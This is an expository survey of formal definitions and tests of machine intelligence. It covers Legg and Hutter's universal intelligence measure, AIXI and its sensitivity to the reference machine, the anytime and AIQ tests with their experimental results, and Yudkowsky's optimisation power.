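The range of environments should be as wide as possible, but it can't include every probability distribution. Most distributions have no finite description, so no computer could use them to test an agent, and most have little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter therefore include only environments whose probabilities a program can compute. The outcomes can still be random. For example, a very short program can compute the probability that a fair coin lands heads, even though no program can predict how it will land.

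An environment's weight halves with each extra bit in its shortest program. In the programs' format, no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, so the weights add up to at most 1. Each value lies between 0 and 1, so Υ does too.

The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and many hypotheses fit what it has seen so far. According to Occam's razor, it should favor the simpler ones. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards this on average, so simple environments must have higher probability.

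In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), the weighted sum also equals the agent's expected reward in a single mixed environment. Each environment μ is chosen with probability 2^−K(μ), and the agent must act without knowing which one was chosen. If these probabilities sum to less than 1, the agent receives no reward in the remaining cases.

### Why the weights depend on complexity and not difficulty

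A complex environment is not always a difficult one, which matters because psychologists sometimes describe intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity. Legg and Hutter give the example of a very complex environment in which the agent's actions and observations affect each other in many ways, but the reward is always at its maximum. Every policy is therefore perfect, even though the agent will probably fail to predict what it sees next. Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. By this definition the problem is easy, because doing nothing is a good solution.

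Weighting environments by difficulty would disconnect the measure from Occam's razor. An agent trying to identify its environment compares hypotheses about how that environment behaves. If it uses the razor, it prefers the simplest hypothesis, regardless of what the best policy under that hypothesis is. To reward agents for using the razor, the measure must base each environment's weight on the complexity of the environment itself. Environments that always give the maximum reward don't distort the ranking, because they add the same amount to every agent's score.

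This notion of difficulty also differs from the everyday one. A program for perfect chess can be short, since it needs only the rules and an instruction to search every line of play to the end. By this standard, playing perfect chess is hardly more difficult than stating the rules. The search would take impossibly long, but neither K nor V measures running time.

### A worked example

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits. A specialist performs perfectly in the most complex one and earns nothing in the other two. A generalist achieves values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0, in the same order.

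| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's value | Weight × value | Generalist's value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.03125 |
| 10 bits | 0.00098 | 1 | 0.00098 | 0 | 0 |
| Υ | | | about 0.001 | | about 0.23 |

The specialist would have to be perfect in 237 different ten-bit environments to overtake the generalist. Raising the generalist's value in the simplest environment from 0.8 to 0.81 would add two and a half times the specialist's whole score.

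The generalist wins here because it succeeds in simple environments. An agent that was perfect in the two-bit environment but scored zero in all others would get a total of 0.25 and beat the generalist. The formula therefore rewards breadth only indirectly, and scores depend heavily on which environments count as the simplest, which can change with the reference machine.

### How the measure ranks simple agents

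No one can compute Υ exactly, but Legg and Hutter argue that it ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random ranks at or near the bottom, and only an agent that was trying to fail should rank lower. The random agent gets some reward because some environments give high rewards whatever it does, but it can't exploit even the simplest pattern.

Deep Blue also scores very low. It plays chess extremely well, but the chess environment is complex enough to have a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else.

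A very basic learner does better than either. It keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. When an observation comes up again, it chooses the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action the other 10%. Almost every environment has some regularity that the learner can pick up with such a table. It ranks above Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov but would miss even trivial patterns outside chess.

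Adding memory helps in some environments. Suppose the agent can go up or down and earns a reward whenever its action differs from the previous one. The best policy is to alternate. The basic learner can't discover this because its table doesn't link each action to the one before, but an agent whose table covers the last two cycles can.

Legg and Hutter conclude that the agent with more memory generally scores higher, because it can adapt to any regularity that the basic learner can adapt to. This argument is plausible but not a proof. A table that covers two cycles has many more rows to fill, so the agent using it needs more experience before its statistics are useful. The basic learner should therefore learn faster and earn more reward in some simple environments. Legg and Hutter say that it is usually hard to establish which agent scores higher when the agents are more complex.

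People's scores are also hard to estimate. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the senses. Legg and Hutter suggest that people may not score especially high compared with some machine-learning algorithms.

### The playground slide

An agent with memory can still score poorly if it considers only the next reward. Legg and Hutter show this with an environment based on a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest or climb. Resting in cycle *k* gives a reward of 2^−(*k*+4), and climbing gives none. At the top, the agent slides down whatever it does and receives 2^−*k*, which is 16 times the reward for resting in that cycle. The rewards shrink over time to keep the total below 1.

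An agent that considers only its next reward will rest, because a small reward is better than none. Resting forever from cycle 1 earns it 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/16. An agent that alternates between climbing and sliding earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

Because 10% of their actions are random, the agents described so far sometimes climb by accident and then receive the reward for sliding. But they credit the reward to whatever they did at the top, so it doesn't make them more likely to climb again.

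The next agent in the ranking has the same memory but adds up its estimates of the next two rewards. From the bottom, climbing and then sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting twice, so the agent climbs, without needing better forecasts of the next reward. An agent could know exactly the next reward from resting and from climbing and still stay at the bottom forever. To leave, it also has to forecast what each action will make possible and choose its action for the sake of the later reward.

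### AIXI

An agent that took every computable environment into account and planned for its whole life would get the highest possible score. Hutter introduced this agent, AIXI, in 2000.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) builds AIXI from two existing theories. Sequential decision theory specifies how to act when the agent knows the environment's probabilities, and Solomonoff induction supplies probabilities to use when the agent doesn't know them. Without such a theory, unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has stated exactly what problem a driver has to solve.

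Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes AIXI's choice of action in one line:

*aₖ* = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [*rₖ* + … + *rₘ*] · Σ_{q} 2^−ℓ(*q*)

Here *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards, *k* is the current cycle and *m* is the last cycle of the agent's life. "Arg max" means the action that gives the highest result.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum is Solomonoff's predictor, adapted to an agent that acts. It covers every program *q* that would produce the given observations and rewards if the agent took the given actions. A program of length ℓ(*q*) has weight 2^−ℓ(*q*), and it is excluded once its output does not match what has already happened. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end.

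AIXI plans using the alternating maxima and sums. It starts with the final cycle and finds the best last action for every situation it might be in by then. It then averages over the observations and rewards that could lead to each situation, finds the best action in the cycle before, and continues back to the present. A chess program searches ahead in much the same way, but it assumes the opponent's best reply instead of taking an average.

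In an invented example, only two programs still fit AIXI's history, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Under both, pressing the left button always gives a reward of 0.4. Pressing the right button gives a reward of 0 under the 3-bit program and 1 under the 5-bit program. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI assigns them probabilities of 80% and 20%.

With one cycle left, AIXI presses the left button, which gives a reward of 0.4, because the right button gives only 0.2 on average. With ten cycles left, pressing left every time gives a total of 4. If AIXI tries the right button first, it has a 20% chance of getting ten rewards of 1. Otherwise it gets nothing from the first press and returns to the left button for nine rewards of 0.4. The average total is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3.6 = 4.88, so AIXI presses right, even though that press will probably give no reward. It does so whenever at least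 three cycles remain.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIXI needs no separate bonus for exploring. It tries an action whose outcome is uncertain when what it learns is likely to bring more reward later, and it stops exploring when it is certain enough about its environment.

The reward signal isn't essential either. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with other utility functions over the agent's history. An optimal policy exists only if the function is continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future can change its value only slightly.

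### In what sense AIXI is the best agent

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in a mixture of environments, each weighted by its prior probability. Υ is the expected reward in such a mixture, so AIXI has the highest score almost by definition. Legg and Hutter also derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter built to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence.

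Another agent can beat AIXI in a particular environment. If the right button does give a reward of 1, an agent that always presses right will do at least as well as AIXI, and better when only one or two cycles remain. Genewein and colleagues claim only that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all environments with these weights.

The 2007 paper claimed that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. By 2012, Hutter was making that claim for a variant of AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers had hoped to show that AIXI itself would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but that this turned out to be false. With a badly chosen prior, AIXI may never reach optimal behavior.

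In the two-button example, if the program in which the right button gives a reward were 20 bits longer than the competing program, instead of 2, AIXI would need about 700,000 remaining cycles for trying that button to be worth the risk. With fewer cycles, it would press left every time. Both programs predict the result of pressing left perfectly, so nothing it observed would change its choice. It could therefore miss more than half the available reward even though all its predictions were correct. One remedy is to add deliberate exploration, so that the agent sometimes tries actions it expects to be worse.

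No computer can run AIXI exactly. Hutter describes a restricted version, AIXI*tl*, which is superior to any other agent with a program of at most *l* bits and a computing time of at most *t*. AIXI*tl* itself needs a computing time of about *t* · 2^*l*, which for programs of only 1,000 bits is more than 10³⁰⁰ times *t*. Computers can run rougher approximations, including one Hutter describes that learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

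### The giant look-up table

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It could pass Turing's imitation game, although it apparently does no thinking. The same objection applies to any measure based on outward behaviour, including Υ, since a table with a good action for every possible history would score highly.

Legg and Hutter don't care whether a machine that succeeds in a huge range of environments uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They treat John Searle's Chinese room the same way. In this thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese produces sensible Chinese answers by following written instructions. They consider understanding relevant to their purpose only if it affects performance, which Υ already measures.

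This reply follows from their setup. Mathematically, any policy is a table that assigns an action, or probabilities for actions, to each history. Υ depends only on the entries in that table, so a machine that stores them gets the same score as one that works them out.

Even if the agent could receive only one of two signals in each cycle, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences after 100 cycles, or more than 10³⁰. Any real machine that does well in many environments must therefore compute most of its actions rather than look them up. But Block's argument requires only that a machine that looks them all up be logically possible. The reply won't satisfy someone who thinks that intelligence depends on how a system reaches its answers, and testing in more environments won't settle the disagreement.

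### The No Free Lunch theorem

Some critics, such as Edmonds, argue that universal intelligence is impossible because of David Wolpert's No Free Lunch theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that all methods of searching for a solution do equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight. No agent could then be more intelligent than another in general.

The same thing happens with forecasts of coin tosses. Three tosses have eight possible sequences. If all eight have equal weight, any rule for predicting the third toss from the first two is right half the time. If the two simplest sequences, three heads and three tails, have double weight, a rule that predicts a third identical toss after two identical ones is right 60% of the time, and a rule that predicts a change is right 40% of the time.

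Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight environments equally. This answers the objection mathematically. It also shows how much the measure relies on Occam's razor, since without a preference for simple environments a general learner would have nothing to exploit.

Legg and Hutter leave open whether some other theorem might limit the scores of computable agents. Such a limit would not apply to AIXI, because it isn't computable. They add that if feasible machines had an upper limit and people scored above it, people would have to contain something incomputable.

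### Must the environment be computable?

The physical universe might not be computable, in which case the measure would leave out the environment we care about most. Legg and Hutter answer that no known law of physics is incomputable in their sense. Chaotic systems can be extremely hard to compute, but they are still computable. Quantum computers may be faster than ordinary ones at some tasks, but they can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't with enough time.

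Genewein and colleagues note that not everyone agrees that all of physics is computable. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer can simulate. If someone discovered such physics, Legg and Hutter would expect to extend their definition to a new model of computation. Because the known laws of physics are computable, an agent that copes with computable environments should still do well in a huge range of real situations.

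Assuming that environments are computable rules out some that matter to the theory. Because AIXI is incomputable, the set excludes any environment that contains another AIXI, and AIXI can't treat itself as part of its own environment. Genewein and colleagues cite 2025 work by Meulemans and others that extends the theory to agents that are part of their world and can reason about others like themselves.

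Some people think the set is too wide, because an average over all computable worlds may reveal little about whether a system is useful in ours. One could count only tasks that people care about now or might care about in future, but Genewein and colleagues say that a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. They keep the full set and use the measure only as an informal guide. They define human-level AI by comparison with people rather than by a value of Υ, as roughly the ability of a median person at most mental tasks. Superintelligence, defined in the same way, means outperforming large groups of experts at virtually everything people do.

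### Computing cost and built-in knowledge

Υ doesn't account for computing resources, so two agents with the same policy get the same score even if one runs on a phone and the other needs every computer in the world. Legg and Hutter still regard efficiency as an important goal for engineers.

The measure also doesn't separate what an agent learns from what it already knew, because fast learning and prior knowledge both raise the total score. In the environment that rewards alternating between up and down, an agent that alternates by habit from the start earns more than one that has to discover the pattern.

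AIXI begins with almost no knowledge of our world. Hutter says that a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery. A trained AI model has already learned from an enormous amount of data before anyone tests it. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that the right comparison is between AIXI and the method that trains the model. To compare AIXI with the finished model, one would first have to give AIXI the same training data.

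## Turning universal intelligence into a test that can be run

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's weighted sum of an agent's rewards over all computable environments. A tester has to approximate it by sampling environments, stopping each trial after a finite number of actions and finding a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. More computing time generally improves these approximations. The tester also has to pick a reference machine, and more computing time can't make up for a bad choice.

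### Why the reference machine matters

Changing the reference machine shifts every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. That shift matters little for a long string, but universal intelligence uses complexities as exponents, so an environment that becomes five bits simpler counts 32 times as much. Most of the weight also goes to a few very simple environments. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) estimates that about 16 environments, those with a complexity of 4 bits or less, would have about 95% of the weight. On another machine, those could be quite different environments.

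An invented example has two machines, A and B, three environments and two agents. In the left-door environment, an agent earns a total reward of 1 if it goes left on its first move and nothing if it goes right. The right-door environment is the reverse. The third environment is a maze that takes some learning. The first agent, the learner, happens to go left on its first move and is good at mazes. The second, the repeater, goes right every time.

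| | Complexity on A | Complexity on B | Learner's value | Repeater's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 2 bits | 7 bits | 1 | 0 |
| Right door | 7 bits | 2 bits | 0 | 1 |
| Maze | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Score on A | | | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Score on B | | | 0.11 | 0.26 |

No complexity changes by more than five bits, so the guarantee holds, but the repeater now beats the learner.

Changing the reference machine harms predictors much less than agents. If the best program for some data is five bits longer on the new machine, the limit on Solomonoff induction's total loss rises by five bits, however long the sequence is. A predictor can recover from a bad start because its guesses don't affect which symbols come next, while an agent may take an early action that it can't undo.

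### AIXI with a bad prior

Hutter devised AIXI, the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that AIXI can still go badly wrong and has no guarantee like the one for prediction. The choice of universal Turing machine determines AIXI's prior, the weights it gives to environments before it has seen anything, and some priors make it follow almost any rule.

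Leike and Hutter's main construction is the dogmatic prior. It starts with any policy that a computer can run, such as "do nothing". They then define an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, it enters what they call hell, where every reward is zero. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is small.

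If ε is 0.01, AIXI starts out assigning a probability of about 99% to disobedience leading to hell. Nothing it observes while obeying can change that probability, because it would observe the same things whether or not disobedience leads to hell. Disobeying would earn no reward if it does and at most 1 if it doesn't, or less than 0.01 on average. So AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so. The two-button example, in which AIXI might never try the better button, was a milder case of the same problem.

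The damage extends to prediction tasks if AIXI is rewarded for predicting. Suppose it gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI will then do worse than someone tossing a coin. It avoids this only if it maximizes only the next reward, because the threat of hell then doesn't affect its choices.

Another construction, the indifference prior, applies to an AIXI whose rewards count for only a fixed number of cycles, *m*, called its lifetime. Every program on the machine begins with *m* extra bits, and each bit determines whether the environment swaps the agent's two possible actions in one cycle. All combinations of bits have equal weight, so every policy gets the same average score, which is therefore the maximum. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than *m* bits. The effect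 disappears if AIXI's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

These constructions have several consequences for the intelligence score:

- If AIXI uses one machine and the tester another, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.
- For any AIXI, there is a version of the measure on which it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. The tester gives nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever.
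- For any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can.

Even with a sensible machine, a computable agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's actions for enough early cycles in a table, although no computer could work out the entries. The table is enough because Leike and Hutter discount later rewards, so the agent's actions after the table runs out hardly affect its score.

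Another argument for calling AIXI the best agent was that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy and any rival, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival at the point where they first differ.

They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, although it may still serve as a gold standard for AI. Their proofs mean that someone has to justify the choice of language. But because the proofs concern the worst machines anyone could choose, they don't establish that an ordinary programming language would produce an absurd ranking.

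### Proposed remedies

One could require the reference machine to be "natural", but there is no accepted definition of "natural". In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines simulate each other. He imagined moving at random from machine to machine, where a move was more likely if it took a shorter simulation program. He looked for the long-run share of time spent on each machine, but no stable set of shares exists.

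A related idea is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. Someone still has to choose the standard machine, and the rule might not exclude much. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs only 7 extra bits to simulate the ordinary one. The program that lets the ordinary machine simulate the dogmatic one grows with the complexity of the dogma, so a simple dogma such as "do nothing" adds little to its length.

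Tor Lattimore changed the agent instead. His BayesExp explores more than AIXI, and its average shortfall from the best value still available to it shrinks to zero, whichever machine sets the weights. But it has to take actions that it predicts will be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard after falling into a trap with very low rewards, as long as it then does the best it can there. And exploration doesn't change the intelligence measure, whose weights still come from a machine.

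Bill Hibbard proposed leaving out environments below some level of complexity, so that a few very short programs can't dominate the score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that it isn't clear where to set the level. Weak agents can be told apart only in simple environments, and an agent needs more time in a complex one before its score is informative.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, would let agents practise on sample environments from the reference machine before the test. They expect very powerful agents to do well on any machine after this practice. For weaker agents the choice of machine still matters, and they hope that a simple, fairly natural one will give sensible results, which they could test by experiment.

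### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted one test for people, animals and machines, at any level of ability and any speed. They call it an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any moment and get an estimate that should get more accurate the longer the test runs.

They replace Kolmogorov complexity with Kt^max. The C-Test's measure, Kt, depends on a program's total running time, which is undefined for an interactive environment that runs forever. Kt^max instead adds the logarithm of the time taken by the slowest response to the program's length. If an environment's program is 12 bits long and its slowest response takes 256 steps, its complexity is 12 + 8 = 20. The measure covers only a set number of cycles. Without that limit, an environment that checks whether each cycle's number is prime would keep getting slower, and its complexity would be infinite.

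The test also excludes environments in which an agent can reach a point where nothing it does affects its rewards. Mistakes can still be permanent, but some later choice must always make a difference. Draughts fails this condition because a player can reach a position where every move leads to a loss. It would pass if losing in 45 moves scored better than losing in 25. The condition also rules out the hell in Leike and Hutter's proofs. It still allows an environment where rewards vary only between terrible and slightly less terrible, unless the tester sets a minimum difference.

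Rewards run from −1 to 1, and every environment must be balanced so that an agent acting at random has an expected total reward of zero. If rewards were always positive, a random agent's total would grow with every action, and a high score might only reflect a long trial. Negative rewards can be given without punishment. For example, an ape could get nothing for a low reward, one piece of fruit for a middling one and two for a high one.

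One of their examples has three buttons, each next to a cell. A white ball and a black ball appear in different cells, and four arrangements are equally likely: empty-white-black, empty-black-white, white-empty-black and white-black-empty. An agent earns 1 for pressing the button by the white ball, −1 for the button by the black ball and 0 for the remaining button. An agent that always presses the first button averages 1/2, because the first cell holds the white ball half the time and never holds the black ball. Always pressing the second button, or always pressing the third, averages −1/4. An agent that presses buttons at random averages 0, and one that always presses the button by the white ball earns 1 every time.

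The test starts with the simplest environments and gives the agent about a microsecond in the first. The time allowed increases by half after every environment, so after about 34 of them the agent has a second, although only about three seconds have passed since the test began. A person would be too slow to act in most of these environments and would score zero in them, but would lose almost no time.

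The complexity of each new environment depends on how well the agent did in the last one. If the agent averages a reward *R* in an environment at level ξ, the next level is ξ + ξ*R*/2. From level 8, an average of 0.5 raises the level to 10, and −0.5 lowers it to 6. A fixed step down would let an agent fail very slightly on purpose, return to easier environments and collect high rewards again. Under this rule, it would have to accept large negative rewards to drop that far. The agent also never sees the same environment twice, so it can't memorise the answers.

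Another trick for a fast agent is to act at random until its average happens to be good, then do nothing for the rest of the trial. To prevent this, the test counts fewer actions if the agent stops early. An agent that takes ten actions in the first half of a trial and then stops is scored on only the first five.

The final score is the average reward over all the environments. It doesn't directly show the level the agent reached, because doing well makes the next environment harder. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe treat the results at each level as extra information, not as an alternative score. The results they describe for random agents, people and superintelligent agents are expected rather than measured.

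### People and Q-learning take the same test

A year later, *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) reported the first comparison of people and a machine on a version of this test. It tested 20 people from a university department and Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. Q-learning keeps a table of the long-run reward to expect from each action in each situation, and updates it after every action.

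The test had seven environments with between three and nine cells. Players could stay in a cell or move along the links to others. Two simulated characters, Good and Evil, moved in a fixed, repeating pattern, with Good leaving positive rewards behind it and Evil leaving negative ones. Players could see the whole space but had to work out which character was which and where each would go next. They had 20 moves in the smallest environment, 80 in the largest and 350 across all seven, which took people roughly 20 minutes. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, while Q-learning received the contents of the cells as data.

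Each of the 20 people had a set of seven environments, and Q-learning took the same 20 sets.

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.257 | −0.444 |

Both did better than random play, which averages zero, and the difference between them was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.51). With only 20 people, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for either side. But if the test measured general intelligence, the people should have scored much higher. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent and concluded that the test probably wasn't general enough.

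The comparison favoured Q-learning in some ways. The researchers tried 400 combinations of its two settings, running each for 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps, and used the combination they judged best. This tuning took about four billion steps, for a test of 350 steps. But people could remember what they had learned from one environment to the next, while Q-learning started afresh each time.

The test was also much simpler than the one Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had designed. It ignored speed and didn't adapt to the player. Good and Evil never reacted to the player's actions, and the researchers measured the complexity of their patterns by how far an ordinary file compressor could shrink them. Legg and Veness suspect that simple random patterns like these suit algorithms better than people. Harder environments might not have helped people, though, because some participants already found the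 most complex patterns very difficult. Longer trials would also give Q-learning more of the experience it needs.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, add that the patterns contained no noise and that the test required no social behaviour. They still think that one test can serve for people and machines, but accept that this prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". They also explain that the same environment can be presented as a string of characters or as a picture, with exactly the same information, and that people would typically score much better with the picture. A comparison between a person and a machine therefore depends partly on how well the tester has presented the task to each.

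A measure that rates people no higher than Q-learning is far from the usual meaning of intelligence, so it would do badly on Carnap's criterion of similarity. A defender of universal intelligence could still accept the result, since Legg and Hutter suggested that people might not score especially high.

IQ tests have a similar problem. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes simple programs, written by Sanghi and Dowe in 2003, that got IQ-test results similar to a person's. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues infer that a test can work well within one group, whether people or machines, and still fail to put both on the same scale.

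### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) avoids calculating complexities. They generate random bits until these form a complete program, run it as an environment and record the agent's reward. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its chance of being generated, so short programs dominate the sample in the way the formula requires. The unweighted average of the rewards then estimates the agent's score.

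This saves a lot of computation, since finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program for the C-Test meant running more than two trillion programs. But Legg and Veness never know how complex an environment is, because a shorter program might produce the same one.

They had to choose a reference machine, which affects which environments the test favours. A machine like the programming language Lisp would favour environments with a short description in terms of lists, and one like Prolog would favour logical rules. A more elaborate machine could include three-dimensional space and basic physics, which would make the test more like the real world but much harder to build. They chose BF, a language with only eight symbols, which are instructions for moving along a tape of numbers, changing the numbers, reading, writing and repeating. It is easy to sample programs from BF because almost any string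 of its symbols is a valid program.

Legg and Veness added a symbol that writes a random number, so that environments could involve chance. The agent's recent actions go on the program's input tape. The first number the program writes is the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next is the observation. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond, which removes programs that never stop. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit. One bit at the start of each program determines whether to reverse the sign of the rewards, so a random agent's expected score is zero.

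They tested six kinds of agent. Over trials of 100,000 cycles, they ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

1. Random chooses every action at random.
2. Freq usually picks the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0) is basic Q-learning.
4. Q(λ) also gives credit to earlier actions that led up to a reward.
5. HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
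6. MC-AIXI is an approximation of AIXI. It learns a world model, which predicts what follows from each possible action, and simulates possible futures to choose what to do.

This was the order Legg and Veness expected. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI did less well, while the ranking of the others stayed the same. MC-AIXI's more complex model apparently takes longer to learn, and their attempts to fix this failed. Its score rose consistently when it ran more simulations before each action. Letting it learn a larger model seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

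Changing the number of symbols on the tape, the order of reward and observation, or the time limit made no qualitative difference to how the other agents ranked. But these are small variations on one machine, and Legg and Veness call for tests on others. They also acknowledge that agreement with their expectations can't prove the measure is right. It does show that the measure can rank a few learning algorithms sensibly, which Leike and Hutter's results had not ruled out for a reasonable machine.

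### Replications and newer agents

Vadinský (2018) repeated the AIQ experiments in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*. His results matched the originals well for Freq and the three Q-learning agents but differed for MC-AIXI. Changing the number of possible observations again made no qualitative difference, but changing the number of possible actions had some effect, contrary to what Legg and Veness had found.

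He considers the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings and to the reference machine. Assessing agents with adjustable settings also takes a lot of computation, because a fair test has to find the settings that suit them. In another paper from that year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), Vadinský still judged AIQ the most suitable practical test of machine intelligence at the time.

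*Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) extended the work to deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. None of these studies tested an agent built on a language model. A full AIQ run for one would be slow, since 10,000 programs with 100,000 cycles each come to a billion actions, or more than 30 years at one action a second. Running trials in parallel would shorten this, as would using a smaller sample, which Legg and Veness did for MC-AIXI because it needed so much computing time. Shorter trials would also save time, but MC-AIXI's results suggest that they could underrate an agent that learns slowly but does well in the end.

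## Optimisation power and the question of whose goals count

Universal intelligence scores an agent on rewards that the environment supplies, so an agent that pursued something else would score badly however capable it was. In *Optimization*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed judging a system by its own preferences instead. His measure, optimisation power, is how unlikely it would be to reach an outcome as good as the system's by chance. Someone playing chess against Deep Blue can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Yudkowsky thinks it is useful to describe a system as optimising when it is easier to predict the outcome from its goals than from its inner workings.

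### Counting an outcome in bits

The calculation in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* starts with a baseline, which gives every possible outcome a weight. In the simplest case, all outcomes count equally. The tester ranks the outcomes by the system's preferences, finds the share that are at least as good as the one it reached, and takes the negative logarithm:

optimisation power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached).

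Suppose there are a million equally weighted outcomes and the system reaches the one it ranks highest. Only one outcome in a million is at least as good, and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so the score is about 20 bits. The tenth-ranked outcome would score 16.6 bits, one halfway down the ranking 1 bit, and the worst 0. A system that picked at random would average about 1.4 bits, because a lucky pick can score many bits and no score can fall below zero.

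The score measures how unlikely an outcome this good would be if nothing were steering towards it. Yudkowsky therefore treats a high score as strong evidence that something was steering. But one commenter pointed out that if any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against there being one, even though an outcome that good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 times.

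A single outcome may also be luck. Another comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines a puzzle with eight states and a solver that always reaches the best one. The solver scores 3 bits on one attempt and 6 bits over two, so the total must be divided by the number of attempts, or the solver would seem to grow stronger with use. Yudkowsky suggests scoring plans as well as outcomes, by measuring the share of all possible plans whose expected value is at least as high as the chosen plan's. The tester must then also know how much the system values each outcome and how likely each plan is to succeed. A system that forecasts better than the tester will get too low a score.

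### Why Yudkowsky divides by resources

By this measure, the best method is usually to try every possibility, however long it takes. Evolution also scores very highly. It produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, but it needed millions of species and billions of years. Yudkowsky considers evolution stupid by human standards because engineers achieve much more for the time and materials they use.

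*Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* measures intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources a system needs, or by the optimisation that went into the system beforehand. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* gives a reason for the division. If Bill Gates gave someone ten billion dollars, that person could achieve far more goals in far more environments, but few people would say they had become more intelligent.

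Taken literally, the division gives odd results. Suppose a program makes random guesses and keeps the best. With 1,000 guesses it will typically reach about the top thousandth of outcomes, which is 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per guess. With a million guesses it will reach about 20 bits, or 0.00002 per guess. The same method looks 500 times less intelligent because it ran longer, and a single random guess, at 1.4 bits, scores higher than both. It is safer to compare systems that have the same resources, or to compare the resources they need to reach the same result. Yudkowsky mentions a version of the second approach.

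What counts as a resource isn't always clear, either. A comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* defines a resource as something a system could have spent on another goal. By this definition, money is a resource for someone who wants a house, but not for a miser who wants only money. The divisor therefore depends on the system's goals, which the tester may not know.

### Small targets that are easy to hit

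Shane Legg argued against Yudkowsky that a tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to find. If the landscape slopes steadily up to its highest point, a program that always steps uphill will get there, and making the landscape bigger raises the program's score in bits without making the problem any harder.

Another commenter compared two tasks, the easier of which scores higher. In the first, a program must output ten million bits in which no two neighbours are the same. A few lines of code can do this, but only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the ten million bits must form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. This is much harder, but far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits.

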